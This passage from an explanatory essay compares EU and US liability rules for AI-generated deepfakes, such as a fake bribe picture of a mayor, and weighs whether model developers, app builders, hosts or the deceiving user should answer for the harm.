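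If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, it is liable for defects in that software, and the victim cannot claim from the volunteer who wrote it. An app builder who loads a hobbyist's adapter is therefore solely liable for defects in the adapter. If the defective component came from a commercial supplier, the victim can claim the full amount from either company. A licence disclaimer does not protect either company from the victim's claim.

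Someone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. Unlike the Commission's test for model providers, this one does not depend on how much computation was used, so a firm that briefly trained a general image model to undress people, and sold the result, could qualify as the manufacturer.

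Oddly, the condition about foresight could let the firm argue that its change was not substantial if the developer's risk assessment predicted that others would train the model to undress people. That argument would not help a firm selling a finished app, which is a manufacturer anyway, but it might help one that sells only modified weights.

The original developer has a defense if it shows that the defect probably arose after release, unless the cause was within its control. The maker of an interface program does not become responsible for every adapter just because the program can load them, since Recital 18 does not treat a technical possibility as consent. A court can still consider the foreseeable effect of adapters in deciding whether the program itself is safe enough.

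### Which deepfake harms the Directive covers

Under the Directive, victims can claim only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Privacy violations and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves, so the mayor cannot claim for a lost reputation, office or salary, even if the app was defective. The Directive does not affect claims under defamation or data-protection law.

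A sexual fake could lead to a different result. If an app without filters produces a naked picture of the mayor, and a doctor certifies that the mayor has depression as a result, the mayor could claim the cost of therapy and lost income, even without being the app's customer. Compensation for suffering depends on national law. The app builder cannot reduce its liability by blaming the anonymous user, because a third party's act does not reduce liability for a defective product.

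The mayor would still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Courts must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the EU ban on sexual deepfakes may be such a rule. They must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive", which would help victims. In a survey updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) notes that the Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm.

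Under the Directive, if a victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor must name one, or its own supplier, within one month or become liable. This rule will rarely apply to model hosts, because a platform is treated like a distributor only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and gives the impression that it, or a trader under its control, supplies the product. A hobbyist's free adapter involves no trader. The rule also concerns the missing maker of the *software*, so it does not help a victim who cannot find the person who made the picture.

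Victims can use the new rules only once their country has adopted them. By Covington's count, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

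### American claims against model makers

An American victim can sue the company that made the model for negligence or for a defective product, mostly under state law. To prove negligence, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. To prove a defective design, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The company can reply that a stranger chose to make the fake, and that product liability law developed around physical injuries rather than harm to reputation.

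Courts have begun to let claims against AI companies go forward. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's death, allowed almost all the claims against Character Technologies and Google to proceed, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. A proposed class action over Grok's sexual images combines claims of defective design and negligence with defamation and misuse of a person's likeness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. The judge has refused to pause that case or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Both cases involve companies that ran the service themselves. A developer that published weights could also argue that it controlled neither the app nor the computer that produced the fake.

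A defendant may also invoke Section 230, but it does not protect a service from claims over content that the service helped to create. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two rulings in which Judge Richard Seeborg applied this distinction on the same day in March 2026. In both cases, the plaintiffs had lost money after seeing fraudulent investment ads on Meta's services. In *Bouck*, they alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the ads' text and images, and the judge refused to apply Section 230 because that language was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and the judge dismissed the case because the scammers had written the content and Meta had supplied neutral tools.

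The app builder in the mayor's case resembles Meta in *Bouck* because its system generated the picture. A host that only stores the model is closer to *Suddeth*, or to Google in a recent suit over scam apps in its Play Store. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that Google defeated that suit on Section 230 grounds, at least for now.

A developer who publishes weights fits neither case well. Its model created the picture, but on someone else's computer and without using the developer's online services. The developer could argue that the model is a neutral tool. The mayor could answer that the claim concerns the design of the developer's own product, and that Section 230 was never meant for a file that runs offline. The mayor's argument seems better, but no higher court has settled the point. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section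 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI early in a case.

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 can still lose. In June, Judge Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* after all, because federal securities law bars state-law suits of that kind. The mayor would instead have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

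### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. It covers reputational injury and serious emotional distress, which would make it far more useful to the mayor than the EU Directive. The bill defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, with no exception for free releases. A "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates a system, even for personal use, so a private person at home would count as one, unlike under the EU AI Act.

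Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects, including when people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. They could not use their terms and conditions to avoid this liability. A deployer who substantially modifies a system, or causes harm by intentionally misusing it, would be liable as if they were the developer. That rule would cover both the consultant and the person with a grudge, but it would help only if the mayor could find them.

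Under the bill, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can also be liable in its place and then seek repayment. But if the deployer disappears, the developer is still liable only for its own failings. In the home variant, the mayor would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. A model that cannot draw people with envelopes is not a reasonable alternative, but one with a watermark in its weights might be. The mayor would then have to convince the court that a platform would have detected the watermark and warned voters in time.

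The sponsors' findings in the AI LEAD Act state that the bill works "without implicating expressive speech", which is hard to defend when the harmful output is a picture of a politician. The National Law Review also questions the bill's fairness because it would cover harm that happened before its enactment. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill only as introduced. Of the selected federal AI bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), only the TAKE IT DOWN Act had been enacted by 3 August.

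### Four candidates

The disagreement is over which of four parties should answer. The table compares them on the points that matter most to a victim and to the public.

| | Control over the fake | Knowledge of it | Money | Easy to find? | Lost if it stops publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Only before release | Knows that people will make fakes, but not of whom | Often, if a company | Usually, though it may be abroad | A model that researchers, firms and hobbyists build on |
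| **App builder** | Over every request and picture | Can see the request | Varies, often little | If it trades openly | One app among many |
| **Host** | Until the download | What uploaders write and people report | The largest have it | Yes | Access to millions of models |
| **Person who deceives** | Complete | Complete | Seldom enough | Often not | Nothing of value |

### Making the developer answer at release

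Durbin argues that letting victims sue will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind" (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a statement from Senator Hawley's office). The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which supports victims of technology in court, also expects liability to make companies think about safety during design and not only after something goes wrong. These supporters mostly have chatbots in mind, which their makers can change at any time. In one respect their argument is stronger for open weights, because once something goes wrong, the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

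But making developers pay for every fake would hold them responsible for the conduct of strangers they cannot monitor or refuse. Many would stop publishing their models. Researchers would lose models they can inspect, and people who edit family photographs at home would have to send them to a company. A rule in one country might also mainly affect the developers based there. If Black Forest Labs stopped publishing and Alibaba did not, the consultant would use Alibaba's Z-Image instead.

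Developers can also object that one more open model adds little risk. They can argue that regulators should count only what researchers call the marginal risk, the harm that would not have happened without the release. A forger could paste an envelope into the mayor's hand with ordinary editing software, and someone who cannot get Z-Image can download Stable Diffusion XL. Closed models cause harm too. Plaintiffs' lawyers say Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers, produced hundreds of thousands of sexualised images around the turn of the year, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

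xAI restricted Grok's image feature on 8 January, a few weeks after opening it to all users of X, but nobody can do that to downloaded weights. Open weights also let people train an adapter on one private individual's face and avoid every filter, mark and log that an app builder maintains. The popularity of Stable Diffusion among people who post sexual fakes on 4chan is consistent with open weights adding real risk, although some of them would presumably have found another tool. For the bribe picture, the added risk comes more from how little skill the user now needs than from realism, which a skilled forger could match.

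Comparing each release only with earlier ones also makes every new model look almost harmless, because a similar one is already available, even if the tenth is much easier to misuse than the first. A low marginal risk is a reason to allow a release, but it does not excuse carelessness. If a developer leaves out an easy step such as training a watermark into the weights, the relevant comparison is between its own model with and without the watermark.

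There is a good case for giving developers a limited duty at release, which could reasonably include filtering their training data, testing for obvious misuse and putting the best available watermark in the weights. The case for making them pay for all later misuse is weak.

### Making the app builder answer

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, bases responsibility on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Once a developer has released its weights, Teichmann writes, "the burden shifts to whoever takes that model and deploys it". In the mayor's case, that is the app builder if there is an app. Minnesota's legislators also made app builders responsible for sexual fakes. Since 1 August 2026, the state has banned apps and websites that let users make these fakes without consent, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block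 Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

The app builder has the strongest combination of control and knowledge, and the public loses little if one careless app shuts down. A small firm may be unable to pay damages, but lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for drivers. The builder can also be hard to find, as the lawsuits against undressing sites showed.

One objection is that broad rules also catch general tools. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticises the Minnesota law as not narrowly tailored. An app builder who fears a large fine for one bad picture may block all pictures of politicians, including satire. This is a reason to judge builders by their safeguards, as the EU ban does, rather than by single failures.

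Teichmann's reliance on control creates a more serious problem. If a developer's responsibility ends when it gives up control, a developer who publishes weights without safeguards is better off than one who keeps the model on its servers and watches for abuse. Teichmann's principle of foreseeability helps, because a developer can foresee disinformation before release even if it cannot stop it afterwards. A duty on app builders also has no effect when someone runs a model at home without an app, and strict apps may push some users to do this.

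### Making hosts answer

AI Forensics and eSafety both want model hosts to do more. Hosts are easy to find, and the largest have money, but a host loses control of a model once someone downloads it.

If a host had to pay for every fake made with its files, it would have to estimate the cost of misuse for millions of models it has never tested. It would probably delete anything doubtful, and small hosts would close. A duty that begins when the host receives a specific complaint would avoid most of these deletions and closures. In the United States, though, Section 230 would probably defeat a damages claim against a host that ignored the complaint, so Congress would have to create an exception.

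A complaint also comes late, because the mayor will usually learn of the adapter only after seeing the picture. Removing the file then prevents only later fakes.

### Making only the deceiver answer

Minnesota's law on political deepfakes applies to users who spread them, not to the platform, according to FindLaw. The state holds the deceiver responsible for election fakes and the tool's operator responsible for sexual ones. This makes sense because a sexual fake harms its victim however people use it, while a picture of a mayor with an envelope might be satire or a scene in a film, and becomes a lie only when someone posts it as real.

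Companies have an interest in holding users responsible. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI sued a user over child abuse material while facing suits over Grok's images. AlgorithmWatch, which has no such interest, would also hold people who remove safeguards responsible, but only if the provider had proper ones in place.

The deceiver is the most to blame, but suing them is the least useful. Someone with a throwaway account pays nothing, and someone using their real name may have no money. Supporters of holding only the deceiver responsible can answer that this is true of any anonymous wrong, and that nobody sues the paper mill over a poison-pen letter. But a paper mill cannot easily help readers recognise a forged letter, while a developer or app builder can mark a picture as AI-generated. If only the deceiver has a duty, developers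 and app builders have no reason to add the mark.

### Sharing the duty

Since no party does well on every point, several proposals divide the duties among them. Teichmann would give transparency and safety duties to those who train models, and risk management to those who adapt or use them. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill in South Korea would split marking and labelling between developers and service businesses.

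These proposals divide duties but don't decide who is liable when the deceiver is missing. Lawmakers could adapt the EU's rule for distributors to fakes. An app builder who received a court-approved request would have to identify the account that ordered the picture or be liable for the harm. This would give builders a reason to keep records. Without the requirement for court approval, a mayor could use the rule to unmask a critic who had made an obvious joke.

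The same rule works badly for hosts. A site could name whoever uploaded the mayor's adapter, but a list of everyone who downloaded a popular base model would not reveal who made the fake. If 40 people had downloaded the adapter, the list might help the police, but it would also expose perhaps 39 people who had done nothing wrong.

A compensation fund could pay victims without a defendant. The EU Directive lets member states use such funds for victims of defective products when nobody liable can pay, preferably without public money. Extending them to deepfakes would require a new law, and someone would have to put a monetary value on harms such as a lost election. A fund would suit sexual fakes better than election fakes, since the costs of therapy and image removal are easier to measure. Levies on app builders and large hosts could finance it.

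The table shows what each proposal would change for the bribe picture if nobody could identify the user at first.

| Proposal | Picture made in the app | Picture made at home |
|---|---|---|
| **AI LEAD Act** | The app builder pays if careless design caused the harm. | The developer pays only if its own careless design caused the harm. |
| **Mark in the weights at release** | A platform can warn voters even if the builder adds no mark. | A platform can warn voters unless the user has removed the mark. |
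| **Identify the user or pay** | The builder names the account holder or compensates the mayor. | No change, because no service took the request. |
| **Compensation fund for deepfakes** | The mayor can claim if the fund covers reputation. | The mayor can claim if the fund covers reputation. |

If the picture was made at home, the mark is the only proposal in the table that could help the mayor before the vote. It works only if the developer is willing or obliged to add it, the platform looks for it, and the user does not bother to remove it by further training. A paid consultant has more reason than a private person to remove it, but may also have a client, an invoice and an office that an investigator can find.
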